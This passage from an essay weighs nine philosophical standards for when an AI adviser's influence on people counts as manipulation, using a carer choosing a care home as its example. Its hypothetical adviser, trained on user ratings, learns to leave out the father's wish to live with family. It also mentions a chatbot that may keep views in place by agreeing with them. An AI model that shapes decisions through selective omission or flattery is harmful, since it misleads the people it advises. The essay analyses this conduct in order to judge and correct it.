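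The second step, like an audit, depends on someone's list of relevant reasons. A related difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that there are several kinds of reasons, including moral and self-interested ones, and it is unclear which of them manipulation interferes with. Lena's exhaustion is a self-interested reason to choose the care home, and her promise not to put her father in one is a moral reason against it. The test can show that an adviser left out the promise, but not how much weight Lena should give it.

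### Why zero shift is a poor target

If a company tries to avoid these disputes by training its chatbot to leave everyone's views unchanged, the chatbot may withhold good reasons. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard to influence others. The opposite vice is influencing them too little, for example by failing to offer helpful advice or to stop a guest from driving home drunk. If Lena doesn't know that a nurse could visit her father at home, a chatbot that avoids changing her mind by not telling her is a bad adviser.

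A chatbot can also keep views in place by agreeing with them, as Walter's "neutral" chatbot may have done in his experiment on Ukraine.

A chatbot can influence people even when their ratings don't change. Suppose residents who search the web raise their support for the congestion charge from 50 to 58, while those who ask a chatbot stay at 50. If the search results were accurate and balanced, the chatbot has kept its users from learning something.

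Zero shift in views is a more sensible target for subjects the user hasn't raised than for subjects they ask about. Someone planning a trip has not asked for arguments about basic income, so any shift in their views on it needs a special justification. By contrast, someone who asks for advice on a hard decision is usually open to changing their mind.

### One shift, nine standards

Suppose researchers recruit several thousand people who face Lena's decision and randomly assign some of them an AI adviser. Everyone rates how strongly they favour the care home, from 0 to 100. The average is 50 without an adviser and 58 with one, so the treatment effect is 8 points.

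The adviser's statements are all true, but it usually leaves out the father's wish to live with family. Nobody told it to do this. The company trained it on users' ratings, and tired carers gave higher ratings to answers that made the care home easier to choose. The table applies each standard to the same 8 points, using invented findings.

| Standard | Finding | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | The same considerations on a plain page have an effect of 7 points | Acceptable |
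| Faulty mental states | People hold no new false beliefs, but many overlook a wish that they had called important beforehand | Acceptable if manipulation requires intent, manipulative if the ideals are objective |
| Hidden influence | Few people notice the omission, even when invited to look for one | Manipulative |
| Pressure | The chatbot drops the subject when asked | Acceptable |
| Carelessness | The company never checked what the answers left out | Manipulative |
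| Deliberation | Carers who deliberated together moved 3 points toward the care home | Acceptable |
| Endorsement | 70 percent of advised people approve after learning of the omission, compared with 35 percent of the comparison group | Unclear |
| Understanding | People state the case for the care home better, and the case for living together worse | Unacceptable |
| Reasons | When the adviser also mentions the father's wish, its effect is 2 points | Mostly unacceptable |

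Counting the verdicts would be a mistake, because some standards detect things that others can't. The shift passes the deliberation standard because its direction matches, although 6 of its 8 points depend on the omission. The page has nearly the same effect as the conversation because it omits the same wish.

The reasons test is the most useful here because it identifies a cause the company can fix. An adviser that mentioned the father's wish would still move people 2 points toward the care home, but they would have seen that wish before deciding. A company that insisted on zero shift would also have to remove those 2 points, perhaps by leaving out a good argument for the care home.
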